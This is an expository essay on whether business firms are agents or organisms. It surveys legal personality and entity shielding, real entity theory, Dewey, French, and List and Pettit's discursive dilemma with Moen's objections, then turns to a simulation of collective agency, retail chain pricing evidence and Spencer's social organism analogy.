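# Firms as Agents and Organisms: The Analogy and Its Limits

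## What a firm is made of, and what it means to call it emergent

A firm is an incorporated business, an organisation that owns property, hires people and makes contracts in its own name. Nearly every large business in the world takes this form (Gindis and Petrin, *Economic Analysis of Corporate Law*, 2020). Lawyers, philosophers and economists have disagreed for well over a century about what sort of thing a firm is. Some compare it to an agent or a living body, and say that its aims and decisions arise from many people acting on one another. Others reply that a firm is only people and their agreements, or that the comparison distracts from the few people in charge. To judge between these views, we need to know who the people in a firm are and what each of them can do.

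### Closing a plant

Suppose a washing machine maker has four plants, and the oldest loses money. The plant's accountants record the losses. Its manager, who wants to keep it open, sends head office a plan for cheaper production, and analysts there compare the plan with the cost of moving the work elsewhere. The chief executive and the other senior executives, who run the business from day to day, decide to propose closure to the board of directors. The directors question the forecasts, perhaps ask for a second estimate of the severance costs, and vote. If a majority agrees, managers give notice to 600 workers, cancel the supply contracts and put the building up for sale.

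Shareholders usually have no vote on any of this. They elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the firm's charter. Shareholders who dislike the closure can vote against the directors at the next annual meeting or sell their shares. In most countries, employees have even less formal power, although German law gives workers at large firms seats on a supervisory board. But the plant depends on employees' knowledge, and they can resign, slow down work or strike, so executives cannot simply ignore them.

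These groups differ in their rewards as well as their powers. Employees earn wages and, in a closure, any severance their contracts or the law provides. Executives receive salaries and often bonuses and shares, while directors receive fees. Shareholders get what remains after the firm has paid everyone else, which is why economists call them residual claimants. They receive this as dividends, if the board declares any, and through changes in the share price.

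It is hard to say which of these people closed the plant. The manager opposed the closure, the analysts only supplied numbers, no single director had the authority, and most shareholders read about it in the newspaper. The headline was that the firm had closed the plant. Much of the dispute is over whether that is literally true or a convenient shorthand.

### The firm as a legal person

The building now up for sale belongs to the firm, not to its chief executive or shareholders. The firm can own it because it has legal personality, which is the standing in law to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Legal persons and human beings have never been the same set. As Gindis (2009) points out in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, the law counts every corporation as a person but did not count slaves as persons. According to Lamoreaux and Novak, people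 in American history formed corporations precisely so that a group could hold property and go to court under a collective name, but corporations did not thereby acquire all the rights of natural persons. In 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

One practical gain from having a firm is that everyone can deal with a single party. If *n* people each had to make an agreement with every other, they would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. If each makes one with a central party, they need only *n*. For a hundred people, that is 100 agreements instead of 4,950.

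Two further rules keep the firm's assets apart from those of its members. Limited liability protects the shareholders from the firm's debts. If the washing-machine maker collapses, a shareholder who paid €10,000 for her shares can lose that money, but the firm's creditors cannot take her house. A less familiar rule protects the firm from its shareholders' debts. If she goes bankrupt, her personal creditors can take her shares, but not a conveyor belt from one of the plants. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) call this second rule entity shielding and argue that it has mattered more than limited liability, both economically and historically. It lets a bank lend against the firm's machines without looking into the private debts of thousands of shareholders, and it prevents a shareholder's bankruptcy from breaking up a working factory. Gindis thinks private contracts alone could never have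 achieved as much, though he concedes that legal scholars dispute the point.

The separation has exceptions. When people have used a firm's separate standing to cover fraud, courts may "pierce the corporate veil" and make the people behind the firm pay. This is weak evidence that a firm was never anything more than its people, though Gindis (2007) observes in *Some Building Blocks for a Theory of the Firm* that many take it to show this. The judge is deciding who must pay, and could decide the same way whatever a firm turned out to be.

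None of this makes a firm an agent. Philosophers use "agent" to mean a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and uses its representations to pursue those goals. (Economists use the word for someone who carries out a task on another person's behalf.) A dog looking for a buried bone is an agent in the philosophers' sense. A shell company that owns one ship and employs nobody is a full legal person but not an agent. A gang of smugglers may plan and act together with great skill, yet have no legal standing.

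### Sums and organised wholes

An aircraft manufacturer might have a monthly payroll of €400 million and the ability to build airliners. The payroll is the sum of the employees' salaries, so it would stay the same if they all swapped jobs but kept their salaries. After the swap, however, the firm could no longer build airliners. No employee can build one alone, and the firm's ability to do so is not the sum of what each can do separately. It depends on who passes which drawings to whom, who may stop the line, and whose test results the wing designers wait for.

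An emergent property is of this second kind. It belongs to a whole and depends on how the parts are organised, rather than being a sum of the parts' own properties. Gindis borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's description of emergence as the "failure of aggregativity". On this definition, emergence is common and not mysterious. A bicycle's ability to carry a rider is emergent, since a box of the same parts will not carry anyone. To call a firm's abilities emergent is to say that the firm is more than a collection of parts, which is a much weaker claim than calling it a mind or an animal.

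Gindis sets further conditions for a firm to be a real thing in its own right. It must be distinguishable from other things, hold together as one thing, last through change and have effects. He thinks firms meet these conditions. Over fifty years an aircraft maker may replace every person on its staff and still build aircraft, because newcomers learn its routines, or repeated ways of doing things. In his account, several kinds of "glue" hold a firm together: legal standing and rules, a structure of roles, loyalty, shared beliefs, and the fit between particular skills and particular machines. He admits that he has left internal conflict aside, and claims only that a firm's unity is generally enough to prevent it from dissolving. This is a weak requirement, since a firm could meet it even if two of its divisions spent a decade sabotaging each other.

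### Whether the whole has powers of its own

However organised a firm is, it still depends on its members. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience, meaning that nothing about the whole can differ unless something about the parts differs. If two aircraft makers matched exactly in their people, beliefs, contracts and machines, and one could build an airliner, the other could too. The reverse does not hold, since two firms with quite different staffs and layouts might both be able to build the same aircraft.

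If a registrar strikes one of the two matching firms off the register, that firm loses its legal personality, although nobody inside it has changed. A firm's legal properties therefore depend on officials and courts as well as on its own people, and the supervenience claim holds only if the firm's "parts" include them all. Even then, supervenience does not separate emergent properties from sums, because a firm's payroll, which is a sum, supervenes on the parts just as its ability to build an airliner does.

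Two claims about emergence are easily confused. The modest claim is that what a firm can do depends on how its people and equipment are organised. This is compatible with supervenience, and one can accept it while believing that everything a firm does is done by its people. The strong claim is that the firm has causal powers of its own, beyond those of its organised members.

Gindis reports that the economist Geoffrey Hodgson's version of the strong claim is "reconstitutive downward causation", meaning that a whole changes the parts from which it emerged. An engineer who joins the aircraft maker at twenty-three might, ten years later, refuse to sign a drawing that a colleague has not checked, sort risks into the company's categories, and want a job whose title means nothing outside the company. The lawyer W. Jethro Brown had the same idea in 1905, when he wrote that members of groups develop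 qualities that "cannot be explained save by reference to the union".

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, objected that downward causes of this kind are unnecessary. The facts about the lower level fix the facts about the higher one, and the lower level can account for any supposed case of the higher acting on it. In the engineer's case, a supervisor sent back her unchecked drawings, a form had a box for a second signature, and a committee promoted the careful people. If these account for the change in her, "the firm" is not a further cause. Gindis, who sides with Hodgson, answers that supervenience gives priority to the lower level from the start and so amounts to a qualified reductionism. That describes Kim's position fairly, but it does not show that the firm is a further cause.

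Kim raised the same objection about minds and brains, so anyone who uses it to dismiss the firm's influence on the engineer has to explain why it does not also dismiss the influence of her thoughts on her neurons. Hodgson's observation holds without the strong reading. Firms do change their members, because the way people worked together last year shapes what a newcomer believes and wants this year. Citing the organisation can also be more informative than naming the individuals, since a different supervisor with the same forms and promotion rules would probably have produced much the same engineer. Both points are consistent with the modest claim, but the strong claim requires an effect that the organised members could not produce together, and the engineer's case does not contain one.

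### The corporation's will, and how lawyers dropped it

Lawyers had this argument before economists did, about a wider class of "corporations" that included towns, monasteries, universities and guilds. One old answer was that a corporation is a fiction. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV taught that nobody could excommunicate a cathedral chapter, only its individual members, because the chapter had neither a body nor a will. A second answer, which suited the rising national states, was that a corporation has only the powers the sovereign grants it. The "real entity" theory arose in opposition to both, and Gindis divides its supporters into three generations.

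The German legal historian Otto von Gierke led the first. He was writing against the jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who had revived the fiction theory from Roman law. The drafting of the German Civil Code gave their disagreement practical importance, as did the new joint-stock companies. If a company was nothing but its shareholders, it was unclear whether the Prussian government could justify taxing both the company's income and the dividends. The English historian F. W. Maitland summarized Gierke's answer in his introduction to Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900). The German fellowship is "a living organism and a real person", with a will of its own, and it acts through the men who are its organs as a man acts through brain, mouth and hand. Gierke's theory required the corporation to have a will because he accepted Savigny's view that rights belong to beings who can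 choose. A corporation therefore had to be able to choose if it was to hold rights by nature rather than by the state's favour.

In 1911 the American lawyer Arthur Machen divided the theory into two propositions: that a corporation is an entity distinct from the sum of its members, and that this entity is a person. He argued that one can accept the first without the second, as he did. In his view a corporation has no reason or will, and its personality is a fiction or a metaphor, but "the entity which is personified is no fiction". He compared it to an artificial lake, which is man-made but not imaginary. The second generation could stop claiming that corporations have a will because it had changed its theory of rights. If rights protect interests, as the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering held, their holder need not be able to choose.

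Ernst Freund, a law professor in Chicago, had worked out much of this by 1897, so the generations are positions that correspond only loosely to dates. He looked for three features in a corporate body: unity, distinctiveness, and an identity that persists as members come and go. All three came from rules that restrict what individuals may do in the group's name. He thought the unity was relative and that no objective test could force anyone to accept or deny it. *Ernst Freund as precursor of the rational study of corporate law* also credits him with seeing that the legal form protects the common assets from members who want to leave as well as from outsiders, which is close to the modern account of entity shielding.

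Maitland's own English evidence fits Machen and Freund's views better than the idea that a group has a will of its own. The Inns of Court, Lloyd's and the Stock Exchange all flourished for long periods without incorporation, while trustees held property on their behalf. Their members had built something durable before any legislature recognised it, and this history can be explained without a will beyond the members' own.

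In the third generation, from the 1930s, writers stopped talking about personality as well. Scott Rowley proposed in 1931 to speak of "individuality" instead, meaning only that a thing is one thing and distinct from others. Adolf Berle, a lawyer best known for his work on the separation of ownership and control, argued in 1947 that the true entity was the enterprise, not its incorporation papers. When one business operates through a dozen subsidiaries, each a legal person, a court that follows Berle can treat them as a single debtor. The economist James Stauss gave the most careful statement in 1944, arguing that a firm exists apart from the individuals who make its decisions but does not function apart from them.

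### Dewey's objection

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that courts should stay out of this discussion. He argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that in law, "person" means what the law makes it mean. He adopted Maitland's description of a corporation as a "right-and-duty-bearing unit" and proposed that the legal definition go no further. He compared asking whether such a unit is a person in the psychologist's or the moralist's sense to asking whether a dry wine has the properties of dry solids.

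His evidence was partly practical. Judges and legislators do their work without agreeing on what a corporation is, and sometimes without any view of it, while appeals to a theory have more than once got in the way of a decision. Nor do the theories consistently favor one side. Lawyers had ascribed real personality to groups such as trade unions both to make them liable for damage and to raise their dignity against outside control. They had denied it both to make collective bargaining harder and to protect union funds from claimants.

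Dewey anticipated the objection that something about corporations must make them fit to hold rights, since nobody gives rights to trees or molecules. In reply, he defined things by their consequences. Having legal rights and duties changes how people and corporations behave but not how molecules behave, and a lawyer can study those changes without first finding an inner essence that people and corporations share.

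Dewey's argument is persuasive about courts, but it proves less than some of its admirers supposed. He did not deny that people who act together form something real. He answered "Assuredly" to the claim that they create a body which differs from its individual members, and asked only why that should bear on legal personality. Gindis therefore places him nearer to the later entity theorists than most accounts do. Dewey's argument blocks the inference from "the law calls it a person" to "it is a person in some deeper sense", and also the reverse inference. He left open the factual question of whether a firm represents its surroundings and pursues goals. Lawyers largely lost interest in such questions anyway. Mark recounts in *The Personification of the Business Corporation in American Law* that after the Second World War the corporation's place in law was no longer controversial, and scholars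 turned to organisation theory and economics.

The disagreement continued in those fields and in philosophy, where four views now compete. The first is that a firm can be a group agent, with beliefs and goals that are not simply those of its members. The second likens a firm to a living organism, whose parts cooperate closely enough to form one individual. The third, held by economists of the contract school, is that a firm is only people and their agreements, and that the word "firm" is shorthand for them. The fourth is that a firm is an instrument, and the question is who controls it.

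## The view that a firm is an agent in its own right

People who hold the first view think the headline about the washing-machine maker was literally true. On their view, the firm closed the plant for its own reasons, which may not have been the reasons of any director who voted. Their arguments start from how organisations make decisions.

### French's decision structures

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French argued that firms have intentions, which they need if they are to be to blame for what they do. He used the philosopher Donald Davidson's test, by which a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under at least one description. A man who turns on a light may unknowingly alert a burglar. He is the agent of the warning too, because turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event, and he meant to turn on the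 light. French argued that several people raising their hands and a firm making a decision can likewise be one event, with a different intention behind each description.

In French's account, the firm's internal decision structure permits the second description. The structure includes a chart of positions and levels, which fixes who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules by which people recognise a decision as the firm's. Some rules are procedural, such as a requirement that the board ratify any closure. Others concern policy and require a decision to fit aims that the firm has already adopted. French compared the chart to a grammar and the rules to a logic.

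French imagined three executives at Gulf Oil who must decide whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They have many papers from lower levels of the company, including factual reports, legal opinions and contingency plans. The people who wrote these papers may have had private motives, but little trace of those motives remains once colleagues have revised and combined the papers. The three executives then vote. French said we can redescribe their vote as Gulf Oil's decision because the structure authorises them to settle the question in this way. If the same three had agreed on the cartel over dinner, without any authority to do so, their agreement would have been only the opinion of three people.

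Critics objected that managers often make decisions in ways that the organization chart doesn't show. French could count informal customs as part of the structure, but it would then be harder to say what isn't part of it. A deeper problem is that his rules determine only when to attribute an act to the firm, not whether the firm has intentions of its own. If a sole owner dictates the decision to close a plant to an obedient board, the board follows the correct procedure but the policy is the owner's, so saying that the firm intends to close the plant adds nothing to saying that she does.

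### What a group must do to be an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter test in *Group Agency* (2011), now the most influential defence of the view. As Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), a group agent must not only have goals and representations, as any agent does, but also be rational in three respects. Its beliefs should be true as far as it can manage, so a firm whose sales are falling should lower its forecast. Its attitudes should be consistent with one another, so it should not set aside the same €10 million for both a new plant and a dividend. And some of its people must be able to carry out its decisions.

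An agent doesn't need anything like a brain. List and Pettit follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom an agent is a system whose behaviour we can best explain and predict by treating it as an agent. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, can predict its moves better by asking what a good player would do than by tracing currents through its chips. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its materials and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which we predict it from the thing's design. Looking at the members of a group is like looking at the computer's chips.

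List and Pettit do not count a group under a dictator as an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are simply the dictator's. They also exclude a group that takes the majority's view on every question. To qualify, a group must therefore have attitudes that do not match those of its members question by question.

Such a group is useful partly because people die and lose interest. In *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, Morrison and Mota imagine a woman who wants to build an airport, which will take forty years. An investor doubts that she will live long enough or could manage the work alone, and a supplier will not commit thousands of tons of cement to her plan. An organisation that can keep the plan going for forty years solves the problem. Morrison and Mota call an organisation's long-lived beliefs and intentions a "corporate mind", and argue that the purpose of any organisation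 is to sustain one. To do this, an organisation needs authorised people to act for it, property, the ability to contract, a way of deliberating, and the ability to make credible statements about what it believes and intends. The people who act for it must follow its views even when they disagree, so a doctor who disagrees with her hospital about birth control has to act, while on duty, as if she shared its view.

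This explains well why a plan should outlive its authors, but it does not establish that anything besides people has the plan. Morrison and Mota themselves hold that what a book is about comes from the minds of its readers, and one could say the same of a forty-year building programme kept in a filing cabinet.

### A decision that every voter rejects

List and Pettit base their main argument on voting. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work, and each worker could bear the loss of pay. Three worker-owners might hold the following opinions.

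| | Is the danger serious? | Is the measure effective? | Is the cost bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Each worker reasons consistently, rejecting one premise and therefore the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each premise, while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If a chairperson holds a single vote on the pay rise, the workers keep it. If she holds a vote on each premise and derives the decision from the results, they give it up, although all three think they should not.

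The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. He rejects requiring unanimity as a solution because the group would then be unable to decide many pressing matters.

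A cleverer voting rule would not help. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining opinions can meet four conditions together when the questions include two separate propositions and their conjunction:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: every member's opinions have equal weight.
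- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality*: the group takes a view on every question, and its views are consistent.

The proof is short when there are three voters. Suppose a court must find a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused an injury and he owed the victim a duty of care. Judge A accepts only that he caused the injury, B accepts only that he owed a duty, and C accepts both. Two judges then support each of three propositions: A and C accept that he caused the injury, B and C that he owed a duty, and A and B that he is not liable. By anonymity, it does not matter which two judges support a proposition, and by systematicity, the same standard applies to all three propositions, so the court must accept all of them or reject all of them.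 The court contradicts itself either way, because accepting them means holding that he met both conditions for liability but is not liable, and rejecting them means holding that he met neither condition but is liable.

The result extends to larger groups. With an even number of voters, a tie is enough, because a proposition and its denial then have equal support and the group would have to accept both or neither. With an odd number of five or more, one can add pairs of judges, one answering yes to everything and the other no. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support remains equal.

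A group must therefore give up at least one condition. A dictatorship gives up anonymity. Deciding premise by premise gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some propositions and deduces others. If discussion brings opinions close enough together, the troublesome combinations may not occur, but then the group gives up universal domain.

### Why a firm would meet this problem

Pettit points out that the dilemma can also arise over time. This matters because boards seldom vote on a list of premises, and directors may agree to close a plant for quite different reasons. Suppose that in March a board of three directors, A, B and C, votes against any new borrowing, with C dissenting. In June it votes to build a plant, with B dissenting. By September it is clear that the firm can pay for the plant without borrowing only if it cuts the dividend. A, who supported both earlier decisions,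 votes for the cut. B never wanted the plant and C would rather borrow, so both vote against it. Each majority decision was sensible, but together they commit the firm to building a plant without the money to pay for it.

The board can treat its earlier votes as binding and cut the dividend against the wishes of two of its three directors, or it can drop the plant or the ban on borrowing. Either way, it has to consider the firm's commitments together, which it did not do in any of the separate majority votes. Pettit calls this collectivising reason, and thinks any group with lasting purposes will come under pressure to do it. He thinks groups that reason this way are subjects with minds of their own, though he denies that they have any collective consciousness.

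Division of labour can produce the same gap without a vote of the whole group. Moen takes an example from Franz Dietrich and List in which separate subgroups each settle one premise. In a washing-machine firm, the engineers might decide whether a cheaper motor is safe, and the accountants whether a safe one would be worth adopting. The engineers all think the motor is safe but not worth adopting, while the accountants all think it is unsafe but would be worth adopting if it were safe. The firm follows each department in its own field and adopts the motor, which every employee thinks is a mistake. Moen admits that such cases are special, but he thinks they count against group agency because an outsider would not expect a group to believe what all its competent members reject. In this firm, though, an outsider who knew the engineers' evidence on safety and the accountants' evidence on cost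 might well predict the decision, and might think it better founded than any one employee's opinion.

The theorem supports a modest claim about emergence, that a group's attitudes depend on how its members' opinions are organised. List and Pettit argue that one cannot infer the group's view of a question from its members' views of the same question. They accept that the group's views still supervene on the votes and the rules, since a clerk who had both could work out the group's view of everything. The theorem does not show that the group has a causal power that the voters and their procedure lack.

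Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. People become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it seems that a group could undertake this only if it were already an agent. The puzzle is less troubling for firms than for informal groups, because founders can sign a company's articles as individuals, company law supplies much of the procedure, and later arrivals join a firm that is already working.

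### Members who vote for the result they want

Moen objects that people who know how a procedure works will exploit it. In the worker-owners' case, all three want to keep the pay rise, and under premise voting any one of them can ensure this by lying about one premise. If A, who believes the danger is serious, votes that it is not, that premise fails two to one and the sacrifice is rejected. The firm is then on record as believing there is no serious danger of electrocution, although two of its three owners believe there is.

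Moen's own example is a political party that votes on whether greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, whether the party should support cuts in emissions if they do, and whether it should support the cuts. All three members know that emissions cause warming, but two oppose the cuts and therefore vote that emissions don't cause it. The party thus adopts a belief that none of its members holds. The lie gains the two members less than it would gain worker A, because they already have a majority against the second proposition. Moen answers that the lie is an easy safeguard in case someone changes sides.

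To an outsider who treats the party as having beliefs of its own, it appears to have ignored overwhelming evidence, but someone who looks at the members can easily explain the vote. Moen concludes that when members behave strategically, we do better to regard the group as a collection of agents, which is the counterpart of Dennett's physical stance.

List and Pettit had recognized this danger. They showed that members have no reason to lie if the group treats each proposition independently and if extra support for a proposition can never turn the group against it. The first condition usually can't be met when the questions are linked. List and Pettit also suggest changing what members want, so that members care more about getting the reasons right than about the outcome, perhaps because colleagues will think well of them for it. They concede that it is hard to see how to do this. Moen argues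 that a theory that needs such well-behaved members describes ideal groups rather than real ones.

Individuals deceive themselves too. Moen imagines a woman named Linda who ignores the evidence about global warming because she does not want to consume less. He argues that Linda differs from the party because she does not contain several smaller agents, each with its own beliefs and each misreporting them to the others. The party's errors, unlike Linda's, therefore have a rival explanation in terms of the agents within it.

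The objection applies to much more than votes. The manager of the threatened plant has a strong incentive to overstate the savings in his plan, and analysts who expect this will discount his figures, perhaps by too much. What the firm "believes" about the plant depends partly on this strategic behavior. But firms also audit, compare reports and dismiss people who falsify them, and Moen does not claim that treating a group as an agent always fails. Whether it fails often enough to be useless is an empirical question, which invented examples like his and Pettit's cannot answer.

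### Useful fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, goes further. He relies on a principle of parsimony, also from Dennett, that we should ascribe no more mind to a system than we need to explain what it does. List and Pettit accept the principle but think the discursive dilemma makes a group mind necessary. Moen grants that a group's attitudes are not simple tallies, but he denies that the group therefore controls them. He argues that members control them by voting strategically and setting the agenda, since whoever decides which propositions come to a vote can often decide the result. The worker-owners' chairperson could get either outcome by choosing how to put the question, without changing anyone's mind. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig also resists the idea of group minds, by treating what officers do in a firm's name as action by proxy.

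Talk of group agents may still be useful. In a 2014 article that Moen discusses, Pettit distinguished three ways such talk could be a fiction. It could be a figure of speech, as when we say "the company thinks" because that is shorter than listing people. It could be a practical device that lets one person speak for many, which is how Pettit reads Thomas Hobbes on the state. Or it could be a modelling assumption, as when scholars of international relations write that country A wants to cut its defence budget if country B does.

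Pettit argued that none of these fits an organised group. He agrees that "the bond market" is an agent only by metaphor. Hobbes had written that whatever most members say "must be considered as the voice of them all", but among the worker-owners a majority supports each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. A spokesperson has to give suppliers, courts and banks a consistent account of the company's position, so she cannot just repeat what most members think. What she says must express some other set of attitudes, which Pettit attributes to the group.

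His reply works against Hobbes, and against anyone who thinks that a firm's attitudes are shorthand for what most of its people think. It is weaker against Moen, who can agree that the attitudes are new and still point out that particular people's reasoning produced them. If a chairperson chose the procedure to get her way, naming her is the better explanation. But naming the present managers explains little if a long-dead founder wrote the procedure, nobody foresaw its result, and any other managers would have followed it. One could still call the group agent a very useful fiction, though on Dennett's account being an agent is just being best understood as one, so a useful enough fiction would be hard to tell from a real agent.

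Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, doubts that logic can establish that collective agents exist. In her view, List and Pettit start from everyday sentences in which "Russia" or "Facebook" does something, read them literally, and use formal arguments to support that reading. She asks instead what our best scientific theories require, and turns to the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. On his account, early humans who hunted an antelope together had a common goal, and each knew his own part and his partner's, whereas people who run to the same shelter in a storm merely want the same thing at the same time. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees hunting monkeys are more like the people in the storm, because each tries to grab the catch for itself. As human groups grew, shared conventions allowed strangers to cooperate without arranging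 it in person. Spiegel calls such cooperation the synchronisation of individuals, in which a rule combines their separate intentions into a common one without creating a further entity.

This account fits hunters who agree to hunt an antelope, because the common intention is also the intention of each. The worker-owners are a harder case, because premise voting commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose. They meet Spiegel's minimum condition, that members agree on being a group, so she can still maintain that only three people and a procedure exist. But an electrician who wants to know whether the company will hire her should look at the recorded decision, because the owners' individual preferences would give her the wrong answer.

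### A test on simulated countries

Both sides appeal to prediction, so it would help to measure how well a single-agent model predicts. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a way to do this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They mainly worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, but they intend the method for biological groups as well. They build a detailed model that contains every individual and a simpler one in which the group is a single agent. The simpler model is good if it still predicts correctly after someone intervenes in the detailed one, for instance by changing what some of the members want. Anything can count as an agent that is indifferent between outcomes, since no behaviour would contradict that description. They call such agency trivial and look for behaviour that changes with the circumstances.

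Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a learning program with two parts. The "actor" picks the action for which the "critic" predicts the highest reward, and the critic is trained only to predict accurately. Neither part maximises the reward itself. Yet they prove that, for a one-step version of the program, a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a faithful simplification. A whole can therefore have a goal, in this behavioural sense, that none of its parts has.

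For voting, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

*a*<sub>ci</sub>*q*<sub>c</sub> − *b*<sub>ci</sub>*q*<sub>c</sub>² − *d*<sub>ci</sub>*Q*²,

where *q*<sub>c</sub> is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. Citizens thus gain from some pollution at home, but they lose from too much of it and from the global total, and the weights *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The simpler model gives each country one utility function of the same form, with weights *A*, *B* and *D*, as if it were one large citizen. Such a country would choose

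*q*<sub>c</sub> = *A*<sub>c</sub>/2*B*<sub>c</sub> − (*D*<sub>c</sub>/*B*<sub>c</sub>)*Q*.

The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences about pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to predict from these changes how each country's preferences would change, and compared the resulting pollution forecast with the level that the citizens' votes produced. Their baseline was a forecast that ignored the changes.

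The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule has voters report how much each outcome is worth to them and pay for the loss their report causes others. Under this rule, the single-agent model cut the prediction error by 95.0%, from 1.254 to 0.062. Under median voting, where the middle choice wins, the error fell by 88.6%. When a randomly selected citizen decided for each country, the error rose by 9.3%. On this measure, whether the same citizens look like one agent depends on the decision rule.

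The simulation models countries rather than firms, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. The first result is also less surprising than it looks, because the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule selects the outcome with the greatest total value to the voters, and a sum of utilities of this form has the same form. The country behaves like one agent, but its goal is a sum of its citizens' goals rather than the emergent kind of goal that List and Pettit need. The test also has little bearing on Moen's objection, because in standard theory none of the three rules gives voters in such a setting a reason to lie.

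The random rule differs from lasting control by one person. A different citizen may decide each time under the random rule, so a country's conduct depends on who is drawn. A founder with most of the votes in a firm decides every time, and her aims may be fairly steady. A single-agent model might predict her firm very well, but List and Pettit would say that the agent is the founder rather than the firm.

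### What shops charge

Research on real firms also bears on this question. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) used scanner data from 2006 to 2014 to examine the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains. A chain's stores can serve very different customers. In the average chain, customers' income per person is about $23,100 at a store near the bottom of the range and $41,600 at one near the top. Some stores have almost no competitors within ten kilometres, while others have about nine.

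A seller who wants the greatest profit charges more where customers are less sensitive to price. In a typical chain, a 1% price rise is estimated to reduce the quantity sold by 2.22% in relatively insensitive stores and by 2.81% in relatively sensitive ones. The most profitable prices are then about 1.82 and 1.55 times the cost of supplying one more unit, so prices in the two kinds of store should differ by 17%, but they differed by 0.4%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by varying its prices. They also found nearly uniform prices in chains of drugstores and general discount stores.

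When 114 stores passed from one chain to another, their prices switched abruptly from following the old owner's to following the new owner's, although the neighbourhoods and shoppers had not suddenly changed. Price differences between chains, unlike those within a chain, are roughly what the profit-seeking model predicts. For every additional $10,000 of customer income, prices are 4.2% higher when comparing chains, but less than 0.5% higher when comparing stores within the same chain.

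A single profit-seeking agent might behave like this if it feared that shoppers who compared prices would feel cheated and go elsewhere. People in the industry often gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow this explanation. The other one they heard most was managerial inertia, which covers both habit and conflicts between owners and managers. They suspect that inertia matters more but do not claim to have settled the question. A chain that loses money out of habit could still be an agent, since people also keep habits that lose them money. But if the cause is a conflict between owners and managers, the prices reflect the aims of particular people inside the chain, which is closer to Moen's picture.

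Knowing which chain owns a shop helps more in forecasting the price of its soup than asking what price would be most profitable there. Predicting the price from the chain is what Dennett calls taking the design stance. It works because the chain has a pricing policy and people who apply it, much as French's account of decision structures would suggest, and it does not require the chain to have beliefs or goals. The assumption that each chain seeks profit works much better for comparisons between chains. A supermarket company is therefore easier to understand as an agent when one compares it with its rivals than when one compares two of its own stores.

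## The view that a firm is like a living organism

The second view compares firms with plants and animals, and is mainly about how a firm keeps itself going rather than how it decides. A chess computer can pass Dennett's test for being an agent, but it is not alive and does not feed, grow or heal. If firms are like organisms, they should do things that agents need not do, such as replacing their own parts, evolving, and perhaps growing old.

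Gierke called the corporation a living organism, but he was arguing about its legal rights. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer made a more biological comparison in *The Social Organism* (1860). He wrote that societies, like living bodies, start small and grow, become more complex as they grow, develop parts that cannot live without one another, and outlive those parts. Spencer was writing about nations, but his list also fits a successful firm. A washing-machine maker that began with six people in a shed may have 9,000 employees forty years later, many of them in specialized jobs, such as accounting and engineering, that depend on one another.

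Spencer thought Plato and Hobbes were wrong to compare society specifically with a human being. Many of his own examples were simple sea creatures. The Portuguese man-of-war looks like one animal but develops from a group of similar polyps that become organs with different functions. A firm with a dozen subsidiaries is more like this than like a human being. The wider choice of animals makes the analogy easier to defend but less informative, because almost any odd feature of a firm has a counterpart in some invertebrate.

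### The comparison part by part

A firm most resembles an organism in having specialised parts. It has departments for buying, production, sales and accounts, much as a body has organs. Biologists took the phrase "physiological division of labour" from economics. But an accountant can retrain as a buyer or go to work for a rival, while a liver cell stays in the liver. Spencer answered that people move about in their private lives but are fixed in their public ones, since someone else takes over the work when they leave. On this account, the accountant's fixed post corresponds to the cell's place in the liver.

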